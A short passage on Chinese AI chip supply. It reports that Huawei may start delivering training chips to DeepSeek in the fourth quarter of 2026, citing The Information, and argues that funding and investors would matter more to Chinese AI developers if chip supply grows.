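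A larger supply of Chinese-made chips could make money a more pressing problem for Chinese AI developers again. Liang expects Huawei to start delivering training chips to DeepSeek as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Huawei cannot yet meet demand for its chips. If it and its competitors eventually can, a developer's budget will determine how many chips it gets, and losing any investor, American or Chinese, will hurt it more than it does now.
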